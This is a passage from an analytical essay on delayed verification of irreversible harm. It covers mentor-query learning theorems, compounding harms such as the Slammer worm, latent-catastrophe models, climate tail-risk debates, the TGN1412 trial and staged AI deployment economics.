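A learner that asked its mentor about every decision would be safe if the mentor were, but it would be pointless. Plaut and colleagues want the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help to approach zero. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that for any learner that meets this goal, there are situations in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%.

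The result would be trivial if the learner could infer nothing about one case from another. So the model assumes local generalization, which means that if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar case, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. For example, a treatment that is right for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably nearly as safe for one with a 3.1 mm spot.

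Plaut and colleagues build the hard case by drawing inputs at random between 0 and 1 and dividing this range into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action is safe throughout the section, while the wrong one is safe only at the edges, and its risk rises steadily towards the middle, as fast as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can switch from one section to the next, and the learner learns nothing about neighbouring sections by asking about one.

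The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of decisions, so it grows faster than the questions and more slowly than the decisions. If there were too few sections, the learner could ask about each one and remember the answers. If there were as many sections as decisions, each would be so narrow that the risk could barely rise within it, and even a learner that was always wrong would have a fair chance of survival (at least about 61% when L is 1).

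With a million decisions, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the construction has about 31,600 sections, and the learner can ask about at most 1,000 of them. In the rest it has to guess, and half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the learner makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through the run is about 2%. If it asked 10,000 questions in a run of 100 million decisions, its chance would be about 4 in a million. The mentor would be certain to get through either run.

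This is a worst case, and real risks probably don't follow the hardest possible pattern, so an actual medical system may not fail if its doctors step back. But the theorem shows that nobody can guarantee this unless they assume something about how complicated the mentor's behaviour is. In the construction, that complexity has no limit, because the number of coin tosses the learner would need to know grows with the length of the run.

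### When asking for help works

The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a known class that is not too rich. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "pump if the salt reading is below some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff allows pumping at the higher of two readings but not the lower.

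If the class has finite VC dimension, the inputs must also be somewhat spread out, so that an adversary cannot keep choosing the exact reading that is hardest to judge. An adversary may choose every input if the class meets a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension. Even the simple cutoff rules fail this condition when readings can take any value in a range.

The learner then works as follows:

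1. It keeps a list of candidate rules and gives each one a weight.
2. On a fixed share of decisions, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every rule that would have disagreed with him.
3. On the other decisions, it picks a rule according to the weights and notes what the rule would do.
4. It looks for a similar earlier case in which it asked the mentor and he took that same action. If it finds one, it goes ahead. If not, it asks.

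The random questions limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would have done, and the check for similar cases limits how dangerous each departure can be. Consider again a million decisions with a single input between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner asks the mentor about one decision in ten, chosen at random, and counts a case as familiar if the mentor took the same action on an input within 0.0001 of it. It makes about 100 mistakes. When L is 1, each mistake adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about 1%.

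Both bounds get much worse when each case has more features. Theorem 5.2 bounds the number of questions by roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the added risk by roughly T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of input dimensions. The table shows these rates for a million decisions, again without constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Share of decisions on which the learner asks | Added risk of catastrophe |
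|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

With ten dimensions, the learner asks about nearly three quarters of its decisions, and the theorem guarantees only that its chance of catastrophe is at most 52 percentage points higher than the mentor's. To match the one-dimensional case, where it asks about 10% of its decisions and the bound is 1 percentage point, it would need a run of 10⁴² decisions. The table also omits a logarithmic factor, which is about 14 for a million decisions. Including it raises the one-dimensional bound to 14 percentage points and the ten-dimensional bound to more than 100, so the ten-dimensional bound guarantees nothing.

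These are upper limits, and a learner may do far better in practice. It also doesn't need to know which description of the cases makes them comparable, as long as one exists and the learner can tell how far a new case is from old ones. For example, a patient's record may contain hundreds of entries, of which only a few affect the danger. Still, asking about 72% of 1,000 daily decisions would mean 720 questions a day. At ten minutes each, they would keep 15 doctors busy for eight hours. Most of these questions are random checks, which the learner makes as often on the last day as on the first. It becomes more independent only in that a longer run requires questions about a smaller share of decisions.

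The result depends heavily on local generalization. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, even in a case that looked familiar, no learner could succeed while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that this holds even with a simple class of rules and well-spread inputs.

### Earning a reward without a second attempt

A learner could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, if its mentor also did nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to learners that must also earn a reward. In this setting, the learner's decisions change its situation, some situations have no way out, and nobody resets the learner to the start.

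A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty of learning by trial and error when errors are irreversible. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. If it has to find out by trying, it cannot guarantee a good result.

Some earlier theories miss this problem because they compare the learner with an ideal policy only in the situations the learner actually reaches. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so by this measure a learner that goes there performs perfectly from then on. The 2025 paper instead runs the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, every later step counts against the learner. Grading a deployed system by its recent performance could repeat the earlier theories' mistake,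 since a system that has ruined an aquifer may still score well for managing the remaining fresh water.

The main theorem states that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of decisions on which it queries the mentor approaches zero. The proof bounds the learner's shortfall in reward by about T times its total added risk in the earlier problem. Because a departure from the mentor's path may lose the learner all the remaining reward, this total risk must approach zero, not just its average.

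The new bound on questions is also lower. For a million decisions, it is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten, by the same rough estimate. But Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, a full view of the current situation and a known class of rules that contains the mentor's. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two cases are, and nobody yet knows how to build a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. They add that a mentor may not always be available.

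### The missing mentor

These theorems address irreversible harm by replacing delayed verification with someone who already knows a safe answer and gives it before the learner acts. They therefore don't show that delayed verification can prevent such harm.

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, a learner that matches him may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe in high-stakes uses, and they suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This standard is high because it applies to the whole run. For a 99% chance of making a million decisions without a catastrophe, the mentor's risk must be about 1 in 100 million per decision.

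If every death counts as a catastrophe, a doctor who makes a fatal error once in 20,000 cases would cause about 50 catastrophes in a million cases. The doctor's chance of causing none is practically zero, so matching that chance is no achievement. For harms of this size, a second version of the result is more useful. It bounds the sum of the added risks instead of the product, and it has the same rate. In the one-dimensional case, the learner would cause about 50 deaths, on average about 0.01 more than the doctor. That is a good guarantee for a hospital, but it would be inadequate if each error could destroy a city.

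The mentor must also answer in time. If his answers took 90 days, the learner could hold an unfamiliar case until the answer came, but that is safe only if the patient can wait. Otherwise the learner would have to guess without the check that limits the danger of each mistake. Its guesses would be no better than coin tosses, as they were in the sections it had never asked about.

Late verdicts matter most for tasks where no human can evaluate the answer beforehand, and mentors are hardest to find for these tasks. Even a perfectly accurate late verdict cannot replace a mentor, because a mentor names a safe action, while a verdict shows only how one action turned out after somebody took the risk of trying it. An action that turned out well may still have carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, and after a bad outcome the learner knows one action to avoid but still doesn't know a safe one.

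A mentor who cannot evaluate the system's answer can still help if he knows a safe action. For example, a doctor who cannot pick the best of five drugs is a usable mentor if he knows that the standard treatment is safe. This is only a partial solution, because a learner that imitates him will end up prescribing the standard treatment, and the hospital will gain nothing from a system that knows more than its doctors.

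An earlier result suggests how to keep some of the gain. As the 2025 paper reports, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that a learner can eventually match the best possible policy with help from a mentor whose own policy is not the best. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. Her proof requires a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world, which is a severe restriction. But the approach is attractive because late evidence would be needed only to choose between options already found safe. If doctors can rule out the drugs that might kill, they can use later results to rank the rest, since patients would survive a mistake among those.

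Old verdicts may also reduce the number of questions a learner has to ask. Plaut and colleagues propose giving the learner an initial set of data so that it would not have to ask about every kind of case. A hospital, for example, has decades of records, many with known outcomes. However, these records cover only treatments that somebody tried, so they are least informative about a new drug or a new kind of disaster.

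The same paper also mentions learning from bad but not catastrophic experiences, such as becoming more careful about food after a case of food poisoning. This is the near-miss argument again, and it is probably the best hope for late verdicts where no mentor exists. The current model does not include this kind of learning. Adding it would require specifying how closely the danger of small errors follows the danger of fatal ones, which people do not know for a new system.

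### Mentors who use AI

A defender of the theorems could reply that the mentor doesn't have to work alone. A doctor who cannot judge a treatment plan unaided may be able to do so with an AI assistant that explains the plan, looks for its flaws and argues against it. The debate scheme of Buhl and colleagues is meant to provide this kind of help. If it works, it gives an answer before the act rather than after it, and it may also spare the 15 doctors some of their 720 questions a day.

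The reply is strongest where danger is easier to check than quality. If an assistant points out that two drugs in a treatment plan interact badly, the doctor can look this up in a reference book without trusting the assistant. The doctor still cannot tell whether the plan is the best one, but can reject it and choose something safe. Many tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate may be like this, since a plan can have thousands of subtle merits but only a few flaws that could kill someone.

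The argument is weaker when the doctor finds the danger as hard to judge as the rest of the answer. The doctor then has to rely on the assistant's word, so the assistant is in effect the mentor. If the assistant comes from the same family of models as the learner, both may be wrong about the same cases, and the learner's request for help would then produce a confident wrong answer. Retraining is also a problem, because the theorems assume that the mentor's rule never changes. If the company updates the assistant every month, answers that the learner stored in January may no longer match what the mentor would say in June.

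Small error rates also add up. Suppose the assisted doctor gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, and one in 1,000 of those wrong answers is catastrophic. Each decision then carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. A learner that copied him perfectly for a million decisions would have a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The company would also need reason to believe that the assisted mentor is safe. If it relies on his record, it depends on late verdicts again, and by the rule of three it would need hundreds of millions of them without a single failure. It can instead test him on old cases with known outcomes, or on new ones where a mistake does little harm. Late verdicts are well suited to both, and would show whether the assistant improves his judgement or only makes him more confident. But to apply the result to cases where a mistake is irreversible, the company would need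 an argument that those cases are similar enough, and no record of harmless cases can provide one.

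## Harm that grows or is already under way

So far, each bad decision has caused a fixed loss. Compounding harm is worse because the damage from a single bad decision keeps growing while the verdict is pending. In the earlier example of an antibiotic that led to a resistant infection, one case became 8,192 over a correction delay of 130 days. Whether the hospital can still stop the outbreak by then depends on the containment limit.

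### The time available for containment

Suppose harm starts at size x and doubles every d days, and people can contain it up to size C. After t days its size is x × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to C and solving for t gives the time within which correction must take effect:

*time available = d × log₂(C/x)*

The logarithm counts the doublings between x and C. If a hospital can trace and isolate 1,000 patients, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches that capacity after about ten doublings. If cases double every day, this takes about 10 days, and a correction delay of 14 days lets the outbreak reach 16,384 cases. If they double every 10 days, the hospital has about 100 days, and the same 14-day delay ends with fewer than three cases, well within capacity. The antibiotic outbreak grows at this slower rate, but its delay of 130 days still exceeds the limit by a month.

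| Cases double every | Time to reach 1,000 from 10 cases | Time to reach 1,000 from 1 case | Cases after 14 days, from 1 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.6 days | 10 days | 16,384 |
| 3 days | 20 days | 30 days | 25 |
| 10 days | 66 days | 100 days | 2.6 |

Starting with a tenth as many cases, or being able to isolate ten times as many patients, gives the hospital only about 3.3 more doublings before it runs out of room. If cases double daily, that is just over three days. Slowing the spread so that cases double every two days gives it ten more days.

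A smaller start may not give people more time to respond if they notice the harm only once it reaches a certain size. If the hospital realizes that something is wrong at 100 cases, it has 3.3 doublings left before the limit, whether the outbreak began with one patient or ten, because a smaller start delays the alarm and the limit equally. To gain time after the alarm, the hospital has to detect the infection when fewer people have it.

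The infection keeps spreading after the hospital stops the system, so the hospital must also isolate patients. If isolation takes five days to halt the spread, it must begin by day 5 to meet a 10-day limit. This lag, or inertia, adds to the correction delay.

### Two cases of self-spreading harm

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer in January 2003, shows how little time there can be to respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. At the initial rate, one infected machine would have become more than 1,000 in about 85 seconds.

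No administrator could recognize the problem, agree on a response and carry it out in that time. In a journal article on the same worm, Paxson, Savage and colleagues concluded that it spread too fast for any human response. They called its payload benign, but the worm still significantly disrupted financial, transport and government institutions.

Covid-19 spread slowly enough for governments to choose how to respond. Liski and Salanié (2026) recount in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* that Sweden had a sharp early surge under relatively lenient rules, while Finland and Norway delayed and flattened their first waves with stricter ones. Over three years, however, excess mortality in the three countries was comparable. Early action in Finland and Norway clearly slowed the virus but did not contain it permanently. A government that acts in time to slow a harm may still be too late to stop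 it, or may never have had the means to do so.

Machines can respond to a harm like Slammer within seconds, but an automatic response helps only if it rests on current information. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which runaway outcomes became steadily more common as the delay grew. Under delay, 96% of runs with reactive agents collapsed, while none did with agents that did not react. The researchers chose the simulations' thresholds, so the percentages don't carry over to real systems. The mechanism is plausible, though, so a delay may help cause a harm to grow as well as let it keep growing.

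### Growth that levels off

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but growth rarely stays that steady for long. If Slammer had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have infected 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes and about 10 million a minute later. However, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003) put the total at 75,000 or more and found that the rate at which the worm scanned for new targets peaked about three minutes after its release. Growth slowed because parts of the network lacked the bandwidth to carry all the worm's traffic, and the number of vulnerable machines limited its spread in any case.

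Many harms that people call exponential have a ceiling. A faulty dosing rule that spreads from ward to ward in a 12-ward hospital can double at most three or four times. If the ceiling is below the containment limit, the hospital has no deadline, though it still has good reason to hurry. The ceiling didn't help with the Slammer worm, which reached it only after infecting nearly every vulnerable machine.

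Other harms do not compound. Wrong refunds accumulate steadily because one does not cause another, so doubling the delay roughly doubles the loss. When harm compounds, doubling the delay squares the factor by which it grows. An operator can tell the two apart by asking whether existing harm produces new harm. Early counts are a poor guide because one case followed by two fits either pattern.

### Harm that has begun but does not show

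Some harms become unavoidable long before anyone can see them. Liski and Salanié model such harms with a planner who controls a stock, such as the number of infected people or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. If the stock ever exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives only after a random delay. The planner learns that the threshold was crossed only when the catastrophe arrives.

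They compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger. The skater can still turn back before the ice breaks, so the harm depends on how far he is from shore when it breaks. In the model, however, he cannot hear the crack.

Every new level of the stock is therefore an experiment whose result may come much later. Liski and Salanié define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. For a single past experiment, their formula reduces to

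*legacy = F × e^(−λt) / (1 − F + F × e^(−λt))*

where F is the prior chance that the experiment crossed the threshold, t is the time since then, and 1/λ is the average delay. With several experiments, each contributes a term with its own date, so recent ones count for more than old ones.

Suppose the water company from the earlier example increased its pumping once, with a 10% chance of drawing in seawater that would take five years on average to reach the wells. If no seawater has reached the wells after five years, there is still a 3.9% chance that it is on its way. That chance falls to 1.5% after ten years and 0.2% after twenty, so years without visible harm are evidence of safety here, but the evidence accumulates slowly.

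If the company keeps increasing its pumping, quiet years may not reassure it at all. Suppose each year's increase has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold if the earlier ones did not. The legacy then settles at about 10%, which is 2% divided by λ, and stays there however many quiet years pass. Each quiet year makes the earlier increases look safer, but the new increase adds back the same amount of risk. An AI developer is in a similar position if it keeps extending what a system may do before the effects of the last extension can show.

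These figures also depend on how the delay is distributed over time. Liski and Salanié assume, to keep the math manageable, that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to arrive in any given year, so every quiet year is evidence that none has been triggered. If the seawater always needed at least ten years, the company would learn nothing from the first nine, and the chance would still be 10%. Relying on a quiet record therefore requires knowing roughly how soon harm would have appeared.

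### Caution or fatalism

A planner who may already have triggered a catastrophe has two reasons for restraint: to avoid triggering it if that has not happened yet, and to limit the damage if it has. Liski and Salanié combine them in one condition, which holds where the planner should stop increasing the stock in the first of the two cases below:

*marginal gain = λ/(λ + r) × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]*

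The marginal gain is the benefit of a slightly larger stock, and π is the legacy. D is the damage if the catastrophe strikes at the current stock, and D′ is how much that damage grows with each extra unit of stock. The hazard h is the chance, per extra unit of stock, of crossing the threshold, given that the planner has not already crossed it. The fraction in front discounts the damage at the rate r because that damage lies in the future.

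If planners know they have triggered nothing (π = 0), they should stop at a level called Q^E. If they know that the catastrophe is coming (π = 1), they should aim for a level called Q^D. The best policy depends on which level is lower.

Q^E is lower when a smaller stock would do little to limit the damage. In that case, a planner who starts from a low stock should let it grow and stop somewhere between Q^E and Q^D, and the stopping point rises with the legacy. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If seawater will ruin the aquifer and the loss is $150 million however much the company pumps in the meantime, the company may as well keep selling water until then. In their simplified model of a carbon budget, a high enough legacy makes it optimal never to stop emitting, which makes the catastrophe certain.

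This follows from the assumptions, but it makes an error about the legacy very harmful. A company that wrongly believes it has already ruined its aquifer will pump harder and may ruin it as a result. The belief that it is too late is also convenient for anyone who profits from carrying on. It therefore deserves more scrutiny than the model can provide, since the model takes the planner's beliefs as given.

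In the other case, the damage depends heavily on the stock when the catastrophe strikes. Suppose the loss increases with the number of households relying on the wells when the salt arrives. If the legacy is high, the company should first move households to another supply, then reconnect them as years pass without salt. If it had already gone beyond Q^E, it should return to its earlier peak and not exceed it. Otherwise, it should approach Q^E. In this case, a higher legacy calls for more caution at first but does not change the final level, provided the best policy never makes the catastrophe certain.

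In one of Liski and Salanié's simulated pandemics, planning starts at 230 infections (in the model's units), and the best policy begins with a complete lockdown. The planner relaxes the lockdown as the health system keeps working, and infections eventually return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the initial legacy is higher.

Liski and Salanié also apply the model to the Nordic countries. They suggest that similar societies chose different policies because Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, which corresponds to a high legacy, while Finland and Norway hoped to prevent the catastrophe. This explanation seems to combine two different cases of the model. A high legacy makes planners more lenient only in the fatalistic case, where it also goes with a higher final level of infections. The convergence they point to occurs in the other case, where Sweden's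 belief should have led to a stricter lockdown. The countries may instead have disagreed about what a lockdown could achieve.

### Correcting course in a slow system

Climate economists have long debated a related question, whether society can wait to see how bad warming will be and then correct course. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) describes an earlier consensus for modest emissions cuts at first, while scientists improved their estimates, and tighter controls later. That plan works if people can still prevent the worst losses once they know they are heading for them.

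Martin Weitzman attacked the standard cost-benefit analysis behind such gradual policies. His argument begins with fat-tailed probability distributions, in which the chances of extreme outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes get worse. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compares two distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed one gives a 1.4% chance of 10°C or more, and the thin-tailed one gives less than one in a million.

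Ordinary observations can barely distinguish thin-tailed from fat-tailed distributions, because they differ mostly in events that nobody has seen. In the extreme case, covered by Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the tail is so fat and people are so averse to risk that the expected loss has no upper limit, and the usual cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

Nordhaus replied that these conditions are very strong. The theorem implies that society should spend trillions of dollars to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it will hit, which is absurd. He also thought that physical evidence limits the tail. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show carbon dioxide and temperature moving together, and because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation overstates how much the gas warms the planet. He derived from this an upper limit of around 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide.

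To gauge the size of the losses, he looked at declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were not especially rare, at 1.1% of country-years in his sample. Still, he estimated that the tail of the distribution was too thin for the theorem to hold unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

Nordhaus is right about the infinite loss, and Weitzman accepts that cutting off the tail removes it. But Weitzman objects that the answer then depends heavily on where one cuts. A cutoff at 12°C of warming still allows a disaster far outside human experience. The economic record is also thin for the worst outcomes, since the very end of Nordhaus's tail consists entirely of observations from Liberia. And a ruined country can trade with others and receive aid from them, which would be impossible if the whole world were ruined.

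More important for delayed verification, this part of the dispute is about how large the losses could be, and bounded losses can still be irreversible. Weitzman addresses timing separately, writing that if carbon dioxide left the atmosphere as quickly as sulphur dioxide does, it might be sensible to wait, learn how bad the outcome will be and correct course if disaster looms. The tail of extreme outcomes could be just as fat, but people would have time to avoid them.

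Carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere for centuries even if all human emissions stopped at once. Calculations cited by Weitzman show that about 70% of the excess over the preindustrial level of 280 parts per million would remain after a century, and about 40% after a thousand years. From a peak of 800 parts per million, the concentration would fall only to about 650 after a century and 500 after a millennium. This is the best case for a response, because no government could end all emissions overnight. The oceans also absorb and release heat slowly.

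Weitzman has the stronger argument on timing, and Nordhaus's 2010 reply does not really contest it. Late correction can limit an extreme loss only if people recognize the danger, they respond, and the stock falls before the worst damage is unavoidable. For carbon dioxide, that fall alone may take centuries. Faster recognition would lower the peak, but it would not remove what people had already emitted. Nordhaus's own advice also seems to have shifted. *A Climate Change Economist Sounds the Alarm*, a 2017 BloombergQuint opinion column, describes a stark change in which he spent two decades advising people to do a little and mostly hold off, then warned that it was nearly too late to avoid disaster.

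Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies, so it cannot show what any policy would achieve. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, the enormous damage they would do would not affect what people should do about asteroids. Similarly, a large possible loss justifies early action only to the extent that early action reduces it.

An emergency measure that works quickly would make waiting less dangerous. Weitzman allows a small role for geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, as a last resort. But such a measure would have to be ready before the warning came, with some evidence that it works and does not cause another disaster. If people first tried it at full scale during the emergency, they would again learn the result too late.

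## Deployment that outruns its evidence

Even when harm does not grow by itself, an operator can spread it by giving a system to everyone before the first results are in. A drug trial in London went wrong this way on 13 March 2006.

### Six doses before the first reaction

Six healthy volunteers were the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It strongly activates T cells, which are part of the immune system. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, the men got their doses only about ten minutes apart.

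Within 90 minutes, all six had a severe inflammatory reaction, and then multiple organ failure, as Mayor (2006) reports in *New England journal report describes unique features of adverse reactions in TGN1412*. All were in intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design.

The harm from TGN1412 appeared quickly and was unmistakable, but by then all six men had received the drug. When doses are given ten minutes apart, the sixth man gets his 50 minutes after the first, who may still feel well. If a reaction takes 90 minutes to appear and doctors stop the trial as soon as they see it, spacing the doses one hour apart would have limited the harm to two men, and spacing them two hours apart would have limited it to one.

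The British government set up an inquiry under the immunologist Gordon Duff. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the inquiry advised giving the first dose of such drugs to one person only, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. The Royal Society also wanted a smaller test dose before the real one. It considered these precautions the only way to keep an unexpected reaction from becoming too severe or affecting more than one person. The European Medicines Agency put staggered dosing into its guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007 and strengthened that guidance in 2017.

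Staggered dosing works even when people have badly misjudged the danger. TeGenero had tested the antibody on monkeys and set the first human dose at a fraction of the level it expected to be harmless. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, calls that calculation dangerously wrong. A two-hour wait after the first man's dose would have saved the other five, even if nobody had found the mistake. But staggering cannot protect the first person dosed, and doctors must have some idea of how soon a reaction would appear. A two-hour wait would not help with a drug that causes cancer after twenty years.

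### Stages, pauses and stopping rules

In a staged deployment, a company releases a system to a growing share of users or tasks and pauses between stages to wait for evidence. It has to decide how large each stage is, how long to wait, and what result would make it stop.

Suppose a company has an AI system that chooses drugs for patients and wants to expand its use from 10 hospitals to 100 and then to 1,000. Each hospital uses the system to treat 20 patients a day. The correction delay is 130 days, as in the earlier example of liver damage, with 90 days for the damage to show, 30 to recognize it and 10 to respond. The table shows how many patients receive the system's choices before the company can act on the first bad verdict.

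| Release plan | Patients treated by day 130 |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 hospitals at once | 2,600,000 |
| A new stage every 30 days | 1,466,000 |
| A new stage every 130 days | 26,000 |

Under the 30-day plan, the company makes both expansions before it has any verdict on the system's safety. The system is in all 1,000 hospitals by day 60, and the first liver damage shows a month later. The plan harms fewer patients than an immediate release only because most hospitals start later. The evidence from the early hospitals doesn't affect the schedule and protects nobody in the later hospitals.

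Even 130 days is too short if the harm is rare, because by then the company has full results for only the first patients. By the rule of three, the company needs 30,000 results showing no harm to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Ten hospitals take 150 days to treat that many patients, and the last results take another 120 days, so the first stage should last about 270 days. A smaller stage would put fewer patients at risk at a time but take longer to collect the same evidence.

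The rule of three also limits how fast the company can expand. After *n* clean verdicts, a risk of 3/*n* is still credible. If the next stage covers *k* times as many patients, and all of them receive the drug before their own verdicts arrive, the number of failures to allow for is

*k × n × 3/n = 3k*

With tenfold growth, that is 30 failures, whether the company goes from 100 patients to 1,000 or from a million to ten million. A hospital can't tolerate 30 deaths the way a shop can tolerate 30 wrong refunds of $50. To keep the figure to one, the next stage would have to be a third the size of the last, so the deployment could not expand. Staged deployment therefore limits rare harms, but it cannot rule out a harm that must never happen.

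The stopping rule is harder to write for an AI system than for TGN1412, because human doctors make fatal errors too. Suppose they make one in every 20,000 cases. If the company stops at the first fatal error among 30,000 patients, it has a 78% chance of stopping a system that is exactly as safe as a doctor. If it stops only at the fourth, that chance falls to 7%, but it has only a 35% chance of catching a system that makes fatal errors twice as often as a doctor. The company should choose the rule before seeing any results, because a manager who has already promised the product to 990 more hospitals will find reasons to explain away a fourth death.

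Releasing a model in stages doesn't help when harm can spread beyond the current stage, as with the single well that could ruin the whole aquifer. The company also has to be able to reverse the release. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, has in effect skipped to the last stage, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

### If time reveals the danger

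Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI if it might turn out to have disastrous uses. In their model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back.

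Society starts with a belief μ that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, so each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. The belief falls by the same formula as the legacy in Liski and Salanié's model. In the numerical example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, and a sector should adopt it once

*N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]*

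N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and ρ is society's discount rate. The bracket is the value of everything the sector would lose if it were stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

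Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. They also assume that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Under these assumptions, they find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

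| Year | Share of sectors adopting, growth of 2.6% | Share of sectors adopting, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as people grow more confident that no disaster is coming. The least damaging sectors go first.

Society should adopt the better technology more slowly, even though this seems paradoxical. A technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong. And when growth nearly matches the discount rate, output in the distant future counts for almost as much as output today, so a few decades of delay matter little compared with getting stuck with a harmful technology.

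This result is fragile, at least in the numerical example. At a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the same formula gives full adoption in about 32 years for the faster technology and about 36 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears. The general lesson that adoption should be gradual still holds, but a government shouldn't treat 60 years as an estimate. Acemoglu and Lensman say the parameters are hugely uncertain.

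They also show that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Firms may even adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation may be terrible for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on use could correct this if regulators set it separately for each sector. If they can't, they can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has been in use long enough without apparent harm. This restriction resembles staged deployment and needs less information than the tax, although regulators must still know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

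All of this assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In the model, with growth of 2.6%, nobody should use it for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of a disaster still falls from 20% to 9% in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification and add that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is true of some dangers, but delayed ground truth comes only from decisions that somebody has acted on.

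### If only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and got different advice. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that a harm comes to light in the first period equals the share of the economy using AI, so the planner learns nothing if nobody uses it and knows the truth by the second period if everybody does.

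Suppose full use brings $10 billion a period and the damage, if there is any, is $40 billion. Money in the second period counts for 90% as much as money in the first. If there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, full use loses $2 billion on average in the first period. But the planner then knows whether to continue, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = $6.3 billion. So if the planner can withdraw AI after the first period, he should adopt it everywhere at once, although he expects to lose money at first. With v as the weight on the second period, this holds as long as

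*chance of harm ≤ (1 + v)b / (d + vb)*

which is 39% here. Without any learning, the limit would be b/d, or 25%. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which appears to be a slip, because his payoff formula gives a plus.)

If nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, the planner should be more careful. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which people can discover the harm without adopting AI, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows the best share of the economy to adopt AI at first in this example. The lab learning results are based on a 50% chance that a laboratory finds a real harm in the first period.

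| Chance of harm | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
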